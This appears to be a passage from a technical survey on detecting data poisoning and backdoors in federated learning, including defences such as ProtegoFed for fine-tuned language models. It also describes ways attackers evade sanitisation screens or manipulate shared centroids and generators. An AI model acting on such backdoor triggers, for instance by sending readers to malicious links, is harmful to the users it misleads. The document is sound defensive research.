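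For a classifier, the training loss on a single sample is usually $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the sample's label $y$. A scan whose label gets a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05, while one whose label gets 0.02 has a loss of 3.9. But a large network can eventually memorise wrong labels, and then the loss no longer separates them from correct ones.

Activations are more useful for detecting backdoors. A small trigger changes only a few pixels, so a poisoned image stays close to the original. But once the model has learned the trigger, those pixels can change the activations a lot.

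Finally, the hospital can compute the gradient that each sample produces alone. For the last layer of a typical classifier, this is

$$\nabla_W \ell = (p - e_y)\,h^\top$$

where $h$ is the layer's input, $p$ the list of predicted probabilities, and $e_y$ a list with 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere. The gradient thus combines the prediction error with the activations. Samples that share a trigger and a false label should pull the model in similar directions, much as Sybils' updates do.

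An autoencoder's error in reconstructing a sample can serve as another anomaly score. *Federated Learning with Anomaly Detection via Gradient and Reconstruction Analysis* (Alsulaimawi, 2024) combines this error with a gradient check and reports 15% better detection than existing methods. But it computes both scores for a client's whole dataset, so it flags clients rather than individual samples. It also trains the autoencoder on the client's own data, including any poisoned samples.

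### How many samples to remove

Whichever anomaly score it uses, the client has to decide how many samples to remove. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 scans, 20 of them poisoned, and removes the 50 with the highest scores. Of those 50, 18 are poisoned and 32 are clean.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of the poison removed) | 18 / 20 | 90% |
| Precision (share of removed scans that were poisoned) | 18 / 50 | 36% |
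| Clean data lost | 32 / 980 | 3.3% |
| Poison left in the dataset | 2 / 950 | 0.2%, down from 2% |

Losing 3.3% of the clean scans will probably do little harm to average accuracy, so a precision of 36% may be acceptable. Low recall is more dangerous. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that backdoors in models of program code succeeded every time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned. A screen that caught only ten of the 20 poisoned scans would leave about 1% of the client's dataset poisoned.

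The hospital doesn't know in advance how many scans are poisoned. If none are, the same rule discards 50 good ones. A radiologist could look at the 50 flagged scans and put the clean ones back, which takes far less time than checking all 1,000. Review works well for wrong labels, but a person may overlook a subtle trigger.

### Voting by models trained on subsets

In 2008, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, proposed a method for cleaning the data that train network intrusion detectors. They assumed that any particular attack appears only in a short period. Their method splits the traffic into time slices, trains a small "micro-model" of normal traffic on each slice, and lets all the micro-models vote on every packet:

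$$\mathrm{SCORE}(P_j) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_{j,i}$$

Here $L_{j,i}$ is 1 if micro-model $i$ labels packet $P_j$ as abnormal and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is the weight of that model's vote, and $W$ is the sum of the weights. The method removes the packet if its score exceeds a threshold $V$.

For example, a dataset might be checked by 100 micro-models with equal votes and a threshold of 0.45. If an attack occurs in ten slices, the models trained on those slices may accept it as normal, but the other 90 can still flag it. Its score is then 0.90, so the method removes it. If the attack occurs in 60 slices, only 40 models are left to flag it, so its score is 0.40 and it stays in the dataset.

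Cretu and colleagues tested the method with two detectors, Anagram and Payl, on 500 hours of traffic from three servers. Anagram caught none of the attacks after training on the raw traffic and all of them after training on the cleaned traffic, with false alarms on at most 0.34% of packets. Payl's detection rates on the three servers rose from 0%, 40% and 64% to 77%, 61% and 87%, but its false alarm rate rose to 7% and 10% on two of them. When they put one attack into every slice, Anagram's detection rate fell to between 29% and 38%.

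This weakness matters for the hospital, because a contractor who delivers scans every month could poison every monthly slice. Dividing the data by supplier would be safer, since the models trained on other suppliers' scans would be clean. But if one supplier serves a children's clinic, those models may also vote against its unpoisoned scans.

### Rejecting samples that lower accuracy

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, also from 2008, measured the harm a sample does instead of how unusual it looks. Their method, Reject On Negative Impact, trains the filter with and without a given email $Q$ and compares the results on a separate validation set:

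$$I(Q) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{r=1}^{5}\big[C(T_r, V_r) - C(T_r \cup \{Q\}, V_r)\big]$$

In each of five trials, $T_r$ is a random set of 20 training emails, $V_r$ is a random set of 50 validation emails, and $C$ is the number of validation emails that the filter classifies correctly. The method rejects $Q$ if it causes a large drop in $C$, averaged over the trials.

The defense was tested against a dictionary attack, in which the attacker sends spam containing a huge list of ordinary words so that the filter learns to associate them with spam. Every attack email made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate emails on average, while none of the 120 ordinary spam emails added more than 4.4. Any threshold between 4.4 and 6.8 would therefore catch all the attack emails without flagging any of the ordinary spam.

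The method failed against a focused attack, which aims to block one future message, such as a competitor's bid. The validation set doesn't contain that message, so testing on it doesn't reveal the harm. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that backdoors likewise escape detection because the person training the model has no validation samples with the trigger.

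The result is also clear partly because the training sets are tiny. One email out of 21 has a large influence, much larger than that of one scan among 1,000. Testing each of the hospital's scans five times would take at least 5,000 training runs, which is easy for a spam filter that learns from 20 emails but not for a large neural network.

### Isolation forests

An isolation forest needs neither a validation set nor a trained classifier. Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced it in 2008 for finding outliers in general. The algorithm picks a random feature and a random cut-off value, divides the samples into those above and below it, and repeats this within each part until every sample is alone or the tree reaches a set depth. An outlier usually needs few cuts. The algorithm builds many such trees and computes

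$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}$$

where $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of cuts needed to isolate $x$, and $c(n)$ is the number expected for a typical sample when each tree uses $n$ samples. For $n = 256$, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. A sample that takes four cuts on average scores 0.76, and one that takes 10.2 scores 0.5.

The method suits tables of measurements, such as blood tests, better than raw images, because each cut in an image uses only one pixel. It also ignores labels. A pneumonia scan labeled "healthy" looks normal among many other pneumonia scans, so the hospital should build a separate forest for each label. Even then, nearly identical poisoned samples can be hard to isolate, because separating them takes many cuts.

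### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a poisoned group instead of isolated outliers. The client first trains a network on all its data, poison included. For each label, it collects the activations $R(x_i)$ of every sample from one of the later layers and subtracts their mean $\hat R$. It then finds the direction $v$ along which the results vary most (the top right singular vector of the matrix that contains them) and scores each sample by its squared projection:

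$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

If the client expects at most $\varepsilon$ poisoned samples, it removes the $1.5\varepsilon$ highest-scoring samples from every class and trains again from scratch.

For example, suppose that along $v$, 90 clean samples have a value of 0 and ten poisoned samples have a value of 10. The mean is 1, so each clean sample scores 1 and each poisoned one scores 81. With 50 of each, the mean is 5 and all 100 samples score 25. The method therefore depends on poisoned samples being a minority of their class.

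Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the two groups separate. If $\varepsilon$ now stands for the poisoned share, and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, it is enough that

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The proof guarantees separation only if the groups' means are at least about 7.7 standard deviations apart with 10% poison, or about 24.5 with 1%. Poison can still separate at smaller distances. For real datasets, the number of samples the proof requires also grows with the number of activations divided by the poisoned fraction $\varepsilon$. With 100 activations and 2% poison, that ratio is 5,000, before a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant. A hospital with 1,000 scans probably can't rely on the proof, though the method may still work.

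The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The triggers were single pixels or small shapes. In the main results, the method left at most 57 poisoned images in the data when 250 were added, and at most 7 when 500 were added. After retraining, the models misclassified images with the trigger about as rarely as a model trained on clean data. The same procedure failed on raw pixels because natural variation between images hid the trigger.

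The rule for 500 poisoned images removes 7,500 images when applied to every class as described. At least 7,000 of them are clean, which is 14% of the clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92% to 93%, but such a loss would matter more to a hospital with few scans.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues use the same kind of activations but cluster them. A network may classify both a clean healthy scan and a pneumonia scan with a trigger as "healthy", but based on different features, and this difference should show in the last hidden layer. For each class, the method takes that layer's activations, reduces them to about ten dimensions, and splits them into two clusters with k-means.

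K-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the client has to judge whether either is poisoned. Chen and colleagues compare three ways:

- **Relative size.** Poison should form a small cluster, while a clean class should split roughly in half. In their tests, however, two clean classes split 30/70 and one poisoned class split 29/71.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. Most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15 and clean ones at most 0.11, but one class of traffic signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.
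- **Reclassification.** The client trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. It divides the number of samples that get their given label by the number that get the most common other label. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54.

Reclassification was clearly the most reliable, but it requires another training run for each cluster tested. It would probably miss clean-label poison, because the poison's labels are correct and the new model's predictions should match them.

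With 10% of the data poisoned, clustering identified poisoned handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. Its accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and film reviews. A person can also inspect the clusters. For example, among the negative reviews, the main topic of the smaller cluster included the planted word "travelerthehorse" alongside "good" and "fun".

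The client can relabel poisoned samples instead of discarding them. Chen and colleagues gave poisoned digits their correct labels and continued training the model on them. This removed the backdoor in 14 passes over the relabelled samples, while training from scratch took 80 passes over the full dataset.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports later evidence that clusters of activations don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

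### Measurements from 2026

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods on small chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, with a bright 3×3-pixel square as the trigger. Activation clustering flagged the smaller cluster only if it made up at most 35% of its class. The spectral results are AUROC values, which give the chance that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The third column follows from the class sizes.

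| Dataset | Poison in the whole dataset | Poison in the target class | Spectral AUROC | Poison caught by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.99 | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.94 | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.89 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.93 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.81 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.55 | 0% |

The decline on the X-rays is less severe than it looks, because the three AUROC values are about as high as Tamang's ranking allows. Tamang ranks each sample within its own class, so some samples in the clean class also get top ranks, which lowers the AUROC of even a perfect detector.

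The failure in the last row is real, since a perfect detector would have reached about 0.78. Half of the target class was poisoned, so there was no minority for the spectral score to find and no cluster small enough to flag. The backdoor worked on 97.2% of trigger images. Tamang's main proposal, a score that averages the two methods, couldn't help because both had failed. A hospital would face the same problem if a malicious contractor supplied half of its "healthy" scans, even if the contractor's scans were a small part of all its data.

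Tamang also tested both datasets without poison. Clustering flagged none of the X-rays. On CIFAR-10, it flagged no images in three of five runs, but 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two. Tamang doesn't explain these false positives. They equal 34.6% and 30.0% of one class of 5,000 images, so in each run a single clean class probably split unevenly and its smaller cluster fell under the 35% limit. If so, an overall false positive rate of about 3% would mean losing about a third of one class.

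### What screening cannot show

All these methods assume that poison differs measurably from clean data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed that an attacker can often avoid such differences. The paper tested five screens. Two used distance from the class average, and the others used training loss, distance to the nearest neighbours, and departure from the data's main directions of variation.

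Poisoned samples passed all five screens when the researchers designed them as a group to evade those screens. For example, samples close to one another don't look isolated, and a model trained on poisoned samples can fit them well enough to give them a low loss. Adding 3% poison raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%.

These attackers had unusual advantages. They knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and the models were simple linear classifiers. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the screens. Screening can therefore stop a careless supplier or a crude attack, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a skilled attacker who knows the method hasn't poisoned the data.

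Screening can't detect model poisoning at all, since a hospital's scans may pass every check while compromised software alters the update after training.

The opposite error is discarding valid samples because they are rare. Cretu and colleagues deliberately removed harmless traffic that appeared infrequently, such as the random parts of web cookies, because it provided little information about normal use. In medicine, the rare cases may be the ones a model most needs to learn. Suppose 20 of the hospital's 980 clean scans show children, and the hospital discards 32 clean scans, including 15 of the children's. It loses 75% of the children's scans and under 2% of the others, but only 3.3% of its clean scans overall. This is the same problem as a server flagging a whole children's hospital, but it happens inside one dataset, where the other clients can't notice it.

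Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class of "pets", and Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9. Both methods still found nearly all the poison. But the merged groups were of similar size, so neither test shows whether the methods would keep a legitimate group that makes up 2% of a class, which is as small as the poison.

### Privacy depends on where the check runs

If the hospital screens its scans on its own computers, it shares almost no additional information. Its staff already have access to the scans, so they can examine flagged ones without asking anyone. Even a report that 50 of 1,000 scans were suspicious reveals little about any patient.

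If the hospital sends its samples to the server for screening, the server receives the data that federated learning was meant to keep private. Sending only the 50 flagged scans exposes fewer people, but they are likely to include the patients with the most unusual conditions, who may be the easiest to recognise. Sending per-sample gradients instead is not much safer, because a sample is easiest to reconstruct from a gradient computed on it alone.

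*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) falls between these extremes. It runs spectral and clustering checks on each client, which then uploads a generator, a small model trained to imitate the flagged samples. The raw samples stay on the client, but the generator might reproduce details of some of them.

A malicious client can skip a local check. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* cites work that limits such screening to cross-silo federations with strong authentication, where each organisation cleans its own data. Even when authentication identifies the organisation that sent an update, such as a hospital, it can't confirm that the organisation screened its data first.

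## Screening data across clients without pooling it

A hospital that screens its scans alone can compare them only with each other. If it has few scans, or if a malicious contractor supplied most of those labeled healthy, it may not be able to tell what clean data look like. Other hospitals could help, but they can't send their patients' records. Several methods therefore have clients exchange summaries of their data, which help each client judge its own samples or help the server repair the model after training.

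### A detector for pooled data, run on ten clients

In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that jointly fine-tune a language model on questions and answers collected from users, without pooling the data. The organisations are all honest, but some users submit poisoned pairs, in which a trigger in the question leads to an answer that invites the reader to click a malicious link. In the experiments, the backdoor began to appear when about 2% of each client's samples were poisoned, and it was pronounced at about 10%.

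They then took GraCeFul, a detector designed for pooled data, and ran it separately on ten clients with 10% poison each.

| Model | Trigger | Poison found | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after local screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Nonsense word | 48.8% | 99.8% | 86.3% |
| Llama | Whole sentence | 47.4% | 98.9% | 91.7% |
| Vicuna | Nonsense word | 65.9% | 95.9% | 40.5% |
| Vicuna | Whole sentence | 79.1% | 91.2% | 22.0% |

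The detector missed all the poisoned samples on one client and flagged many clean samples on another. The F1 score for the first row implies a precision of about 14%, compared with 10% for flagging samples at random.

Zhao and colleagues blame the small number of samples per client, but that is probably only part of the explanation. When they divided the same dataset among 25 clients, so that each had even fewer samples, GraCeFul found 68% and 83% of the poison from these two attacks. On another dataset, FreebaseQA, it found all the poison, although each client had only 200 samples.

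### How ProtegoFed shares a centroid

ProtegoFed runs once, before training starts:

1. Each client computes the gradient that every sample produces alone. It uses only one small matrix of 16,384 weights, which belongs to the LoRA add-on in the model's last layer.
2. The client applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient $g$ as a sum of waves of different frequencies: $\hat g = C_M\, g\, C_N^\top$, where $C_M$ and $C_N$ are fixed matrices of cosine values.
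3. The client reduces the results to two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together. It clusters them in two different ways and keeps the better-separated result. If neither result is convincing, it treats all its samples as clean.
4. The client averages the transformed gradients in its largest cluster and sends this average, the centroid, to the server. It uses the full gradients here because each client's two-dimensional map is different.
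5. The server clusters the centroids, averages those in the largest cluster and sends the resulting global centroid to every client.
6. Each client adds the global centroid to its own samples as an extra point and clusters them again. It keeps the samples in the same cluster as the global centroid and discards the rest.

Suppose a single number describes each sample, near 0 for clean samples and near 10 for poisoned ones. Each hospital sends the server the centroid of its largest cluster. Four hospitals have 10% poisoned samples and send centroids near 0. A fifth has 70%, so it sends a centroid near 10. The server ignores this outlier and returns a global centroid near 0. When the fifth hospital adds that point to its data, the point falls in the smaller cluster, so the hospital keeps that cluster and discards the other 70% of its samples, a choice it could not have made reliably from its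 own data alone.

The paper uses frequencies because, in earlier research, networks learned backdoors faster than ordinary tasks and mainly through low-frequency patterns. But the transform as the paper defines it keeps every frequency and, like a rotation, preserves all distances and angles between gradients. Clustering the original gradients should therefore give nearly the same groups. The paper reports no test without the transform.

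### What the tests of ProtegoFed measured

The main tests of ProtegoFed covered four datasets and four kinds of trigger, with 25 clients and 10% of each client's data poisoned. ProtegoFed found all the poisoned samples in 14 of the 16 combinations and at least 92% in the other two. The attack success rate was zero in all 16. On nine language models with one billion to 70 billion parameters, it found at least 94.8% of the poisoned samples.

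These results don't show how much the sharing contributed, because ProtegoFed also differs from GraCeFul in its layer and clustering method. The layer matters a lot. ProtegoFed found only 28% of the poison when it used the corresponding matrix from the first layer instead of the last.

The tests with uneven poisoning are better evidence that sharing helps. When some clients had more poisoned than clean samples, local clustering alone found about half the poison, and adding the global correction raised this to nearly 100%. In the most extreme test, 40% of clients had 10% of their data poisoned and the rest had 70%. The heavily poisoned clients were split into two equal groups, each with its own trigger and malicious answer. The correction raised recall from 11% to 99%. It worked because the two attacks differed, which left the clean centroids as the largest group. If one supplier had poisoned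 all the heavily poisoned clients in the same way, the poisoned centroids would probably have outnumbered the clean ones, and clients would have kept the poison and discarded their clean data.

ProtegoFed also discards clean samples. In the uneven tests on one dataset, nearly half of the samples it removed were clean, judging by its average scores. When no data was poisoned, it lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many samples it removed in that case or whether those samples came from unusual users.

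Local clustering took 12.43 seconds, the server's step 0.07 seconds and the correction 0.39 seconds. Together, these took about 1% of the time needed for 100 training rounds. Training was then faster because there were fewer samples. A centroid takes about 65 kilobytes at four bytes per number. A client that joins later can use the existing global centroid.

The main tests may have been fairly easy for a gradient-based method because all four attacks used the same malicious answer, which should make the poisoned gradients similar. Zhao and colleagues also tried an attack in which one trigger led to four different answers, and ProtegoFed found only 62% of that poison. But this attack succeeded just 0.75% of the time even without a defence, so the test doesn't show how well ProtegoFed would handle an effective attack with varied answers.

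### A shared filter for wrong labels

A shared summary can be much smaller than a centroid. *FedDiv* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed a filter for wrong labels that each client describes with six numbers.

The filter uses the training loss, which is usually higher for samples with wrong labels. Each client fits two bell curves to its samples' losses, one for clean samples and one for mislabelled ones. It sends the server the mean $\mu$, the spread $\sigma$ and the share of samples $\pi$ for each curve. The server averages these numbers over all clients, giving more weight to clients with more samples, and sends the result back. A client then computes the probability that a sample with loss $\ell$ is clean:

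$$P(\text{clean}\mid \ell) = \frac{\pi_1\,\mathcal N(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1)}{\pi_1\,\mathcal N(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1)+\pi_2\,\mathcal N(\ell;\mu_2,\sigma_2)}$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is the height of a bell curve at $\ell$, and the client treats a sample as mislabelled if its probability of being clean is below 0.5. Suppose the shared filter has a clean curve with a share of 80%, mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.2, and a mislabelled curve with a share of 20%, mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.8. A scan with a loss of 0.5 then has a 99.5% chance of being clean, and one with a loss of 1.2 has a 0.2% chance.

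A shared filter helps most when a client has no wrong labels. If all the client's losses lie between 0.1 and 0.6, a local filter still fits two curves, perhaps centered near 0.2 and 0.5, and flags the samples that fall under the second. The shared filter in the example would keep them all.

In one test on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, accuracy was 85.3% with the shared filter and 81.3% with local filters. Results varied by several points between runs, so this gap is uncertain. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 74.5% and 71.4%, with much less variation.

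These tests used random label errors, and FedDiv would probably miss a backdoor. If networks learn backdoors quickly, poisoned samples soon have a low loss and look clean. FedDiv also discards the filter's results when the filter flags less than 10% of a client's data, so the client trains on everything. A hospital with 20 poisoned scans among 1,000 would train on all 20 even if the filter found every one. Zhao and colleagues saw backdoors begin to appear at about that share.

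*Learning Locally, Revising Globally* (2026) starts from the observation that the global model memorises wrong labels slowly. A client might therefore check its labels against the global model's predictions. Since it already receives the model, it would not need to send another summary. This too seems better suited to catching labelling mistakes than backdoors.

### Removing a backdoor after training

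SCRUB-FL uses summaries of suspicious samples to repair the finished model. In every round, each client uploads a generator trained on the samples that spectral signatures or activation clustering flagged, and the server averages these generators. After the last round it uses the averaged generator to produce 1,000 synthetic samples and trains the model to be undecided about them, so that with ten classes it gives each a probability of 10%. It also trains on 500 correctly labelled images so that the model doesn't forget its ordinary task. The two goals together give the loss

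$$\mathcal L = 3\,\mathcal L_{\text{forget}} + \mathcal L_{\text{preserve}}$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}$ measures how far the predictions on synthetic samples are from undecided, and $\mathcal L_{\text{preserve}}$ is the usual error on the 500 real images.

Wehbi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, with 100 clients and non-IID data. Between 20% and 40% of clients were malicious, and each of these poisoned 30% of its samples. The table gives percentages averaged over all the attacks. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate and then retrains the model.

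| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | Traffic signs: accuracy | Traffic signs: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.7 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 99.1 |
| FLTrust | 65.2 | 68.4 | 70.9 | 54.8 |
| Fine-Pruning | 72.7 | 8.7 | 42.4 | 9.8 |
| SCRUB-FL | 77.9 | 4.0 | 91.2 | 3.9 |

SCRUB-FL did best among the defences on both measures, though it lowered accuracy by four to five points. The 500 real images came from the test set, so the accuracy figures may be slightly too high. The server also needs these labelled images, which not every federation can supply.

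It is less clear that the generators learned the trigger. SCRUB-FL always flags the smaller of the two activation clusters in every class, so honest clients flag clean samples too. When 20% of clients are malicious, the other 80% of generators imitate only clean images, and the server weights all generators equally. Wehbi and colleagues tested the method without each of the two detectors, but they did not test whether the generators matter by replacing the generated images with random ones.

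The experiments also assume that malicious clients poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol, flagging the poisoned samples, training an accurate generator on them and uploading it. Wehbi and colleagues argue that attackers would comply to avoid exclusion, and that a client cannot see which samples it has flagged. But the check runs on the client's device, so an attacker who controls the device can read its memory or replace the program.

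Only the malicious clients had poisoned data, so the server's information about the trigger came entirely from the attackers. If they had trained their generators on clean images instead, no generator would have contained the trigger. The server couldn't have detected this, because it has no access to the flagged samples.

An attacker might exploit the repair by training its generator on stop signs, so that the server teaches the model to be undecided about them. The server averages the generators without checking them, so the attacker could also scale up its upload to dominate the average, as in model replacement. The 500 real images would offer some protection, but they cover 43 classes of traffic sign, or only about 12 images per class. The paper does not test this attack.

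The assumption is much more reasonable when an honest hospital has a malicious data supplier. In that case, the hospital's generator might capture the supplier's trigger. SCRUB-FL is probably more useful there than in the situation its experiments simulate.

### Looking at synthetic samples

A person can also examine synthetic samples directly. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) proposed this for engineers at Google who need to find faults in data they cannot see. Clients jointly train a generator with differential privacy, and the engineers inspect its output.

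For images, they used a pair of networks. The generator produces images, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Only the discriminator needs clients' data. In each round, every selected client shortens its discriminator update to a maximum length $S$. The server averages the updates from $m$ clients and adds random noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{zS}{m}$$

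where a larger $z$ gives more privacy. The server trains the generator using only this noisy discriminator, so the generator has the same privacy guarantee.

In one experiment, a fault inverted the brightness of handwritten characters on half of the phones. The researchers trained one generator on users for whom a classifier worked well and another on users for whom it worked badly. Comparing the two sets of synthetic images revealed the inversion, even though the generated characters were rough.

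The second experiment used posts from Stack Overflow. A fault joined the first two words in 10% of sentences, so the model no longer recognised them. Augenstein and colleagues trained a generator only on unrecognised words. Without the fault, its most likely outputs were technical terms such as "regex" and "jsfiddle". With the fault, they included "i have" and "i am", and the spaces showed that words were being joined.

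The text experiment had an $\varepsilon$ of 9.22, which is fairly weak privacy protection. The image experiment, with ten users per round, had an $\varepsilon$ of about ten million, which is no protection at all. The paper's figures of 1.48 to 2.38 were calculated for a federation of two million users with 1,000 per round. With $S = 0.1$, the simulation used $z = 0.01$ and the larger federation would use $z = 1$, so $\sigma$ is 0.0001 in both cases. The images should therefore be about as good, while each person's influence on the average is a hundredth as large. The argument is reasonable, but the researchers did not run the larger version.

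Both faults were common and accidental. Augenstein and colleagues list faults that affect little data as an open problem, and poison is often such a fault. Differential privacy makes it harder to find, because the noise is meant to hide what any one client contributes. In a federation of ten hospitals, $z = 1$ would give a $\sigma$ of 0.01, which is 100 times the noise in the image experiment. A generator with strong privacy for each hospital would have to hide poisoned scans that only one hospital had. Inspection is more promising for poison that reaches many phones, such as a phrase that thousands of people have copied from the same web page.

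### What the summaries reveal

*SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) shares much more with the server. Clients adapt CLIP, a public model that represents images and text as lists of numbers called embeddings, and send the server an embedding of each sample. The server uses a detector, trained on another dataset with triggers of the same type, to look for poisoned embeddings. With 25% of clients malicious, SABRE-FL kept attack success between 1.1% and 7.6% on five datasets, compared with 3.2% to 16.4% for FLAME.

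Most of these methods come with no measurement of what the shared summaries leak.

| Method | What each client sends | Evidence about privacy | Would it work with secure aggregation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtegoFed | One centroid, once | None measured | No, the server compares centroids |
| FedDiv | Six numbers in each round it joins | None measured | Yes, if the server averages only the current round |
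| SCRUB-FL | A generator in every round it joins | None measured | Yes, the server only needs the average |
| SABRE-FL | An embedding of each sample | None measured | No, the server examines each embedding |
| Augenstein and colleagues | A shortened update in every round it joins | A limit from differential privacy | Yes |

Zhao and colleagues correctly note that a centroid does not correspond to any real sample. However, anyone can reverse the cosine transform to recover the average gradient of the client's largest cluster, which is the kind of information that gradient inversion starts from. The risk is probably modest, since the centroid averages many samples and covers only 16,384 weights. A client's ordinary updates reveal more than the centroid does, unless secure aggregation hides them, in which case the centroid exposes information that the server could not otherwise see.

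Repeating the procedure could expose a single record. Suppose a hospital's centroid is the average gradient of 180 samples, and one of its entries is 2.00. The hospital adds one patient and sends a new centroid, calculated with the same model, in which that entry is 2.05. If the new sample joined the cluster and nothing else changed, its value for that entry is 181 × 2.05 − 180 × 2.00 = 11.05. The server can do the same for every entry to obtain the new sample's gradient, which is much easier to invert than an average.

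FedDiv's six numbers reveal far less. They mainly let the server estimate what share of a hospital's labels are wrong, which could embarrass the hospital but reveals little about its patients. But Li and colleagues go too far when they say this avoids any risk of a privacy leak. If the second curve covers 2% of a hospital's 50 samples and has almost no spread, it describes one patient. The server has the hospital's model, so it can calculate the loss for a record it already holds and check whether it matches the curve's mean.

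Secure aggregation could hide the individual filters, but by default the FedDiv server stores the latest filter from every client, including clients absent from the current round. Averaging only the current round's filters would avoid this storage. When Li and colleagues tested that version, accuracy fell by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 but remained higher than with local filters.

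SCRUB-FL's generators carry a greater privacy risk. According to the paper, they encode the general distribution of the suspicious samples, not individual ones. But Augenstein and colleagues warn that such models tend to memorise unique training examples, which is why they added differential privacy. SCRUB-FL adds none, and each client trains its generator on a small set of its most unusual samples. The server can run the generator and look at the images, so it doesn't need an inversion attack. Averaging the generators under secure aggregation would help, but SCRUB-FL's server receives each client's generator separately.

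Embeddings are probably the most revealing of these summaries, because the server can also run CLIP. If it has a photograph of someone, it can compute the embedding and check whether any client sent the same one. It can also search with words, since CLIP places images near text that describes them. For example, it could find many of the clients that have pictures of wheelchairs. Khan and colleagues argue that CLIP's embeddings are less likely to leak private information than gradients, because CLIP was not trained to preserve the details of an image, but the server can do both kinds of search without reconstructing any images.

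### Clients that skip the check or lie

Besides skipping its local check, a malicious client can report a false summary, which may harm other clients as well.

ProtegoFed assumes that the clients and server are honest, but Zhao and colleagues also tested it with malicious clients that sent the average of their poisoned samples to try to move the global centroid. Honest clients still found all their poisoned samples when up to 30% of clients were malicious, and 99.5% when 40% were. This is plausible because the server computes the global centroid from the largest cluster of client centroids, and a small error in it doesn't change which of a client's own clusters is nearer to it. However, an attacker with enough Sybils could supply the largest cluster, and honest clients would then discard their clean data. Protecting honest clients' screening also doesn't stop malicious clients from sending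 poisoned updates, so Zhao and colleagues add a separate update filter.

SABRE-FL does not verify that the embeddings a client sends come from the images it trains on, so a malicious client can train on poisoned images and send embeddings of clean ones. In the experiments, the malicious clients sent embeddings of the images they actually trained on.

Some methods have the server coordinate the screening. In *FL-PBM* (2026), for example, clients remove or blur suspicious images before training. The server can tell clients when to run the check, but that alone doesn't show whether they ran it.

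### Proving that screening took place

To prove that it applied the agreed rule to its data, a client could run the check in a trusted execution environment or attach a zero-knowledge proof.

In both cases the client first sends a commitment to its dataset, so that it cannot change the samples later. The hardware's signed statement or the proof can then show that the agreed program read this dataset, removed certain samples and trained on the rest to produce this update. The statement or proof must cover training as well as screening, because a client that proved only the screening could screen a clean dataset and then train on a poisoned one.

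The agreed program also has to fix any random choices, such as the random numbers UMAP starts from. A client that could choose these numbers might run ProtegoFed repeatedly until its poisoned data passed, then submit a proof of only the last run. The server could prevent this by supplying the random numbers after the client has committed to its data.

Trusted hardware is the more practical option because the program runs at close to normal speed. But attacks such as TEE.fail require physical access to the machine, which the client has. The hardware would stop someone who had only modified the training software, but might not stop a determined hospital insider with the right equipment.

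Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on the hardware, but they need far more computation. ACORN proves only that an update is within a length limit. A proof for ProtegoFed would have to cover computing a gradient for every sample, in a model with billions of weights, and then the clustering and the training. It would be easier to prove that a client followed FedDiv's rule, which only compares each sample's loss with a threshold, but the proof would still have to include the training.

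Even a perfect proof starts from the dataset the client committed to, so it cannot show that the scans came from real patients or that the labels are right. If a contractor adds a trigger to 20 scans before the hospital commits to them, and the screening misses all 20, the hospital will produce a valid proof for a poisoned update. A malicious client can do this deliberately by testing its poisoned data against the public screening rule before committing to it.

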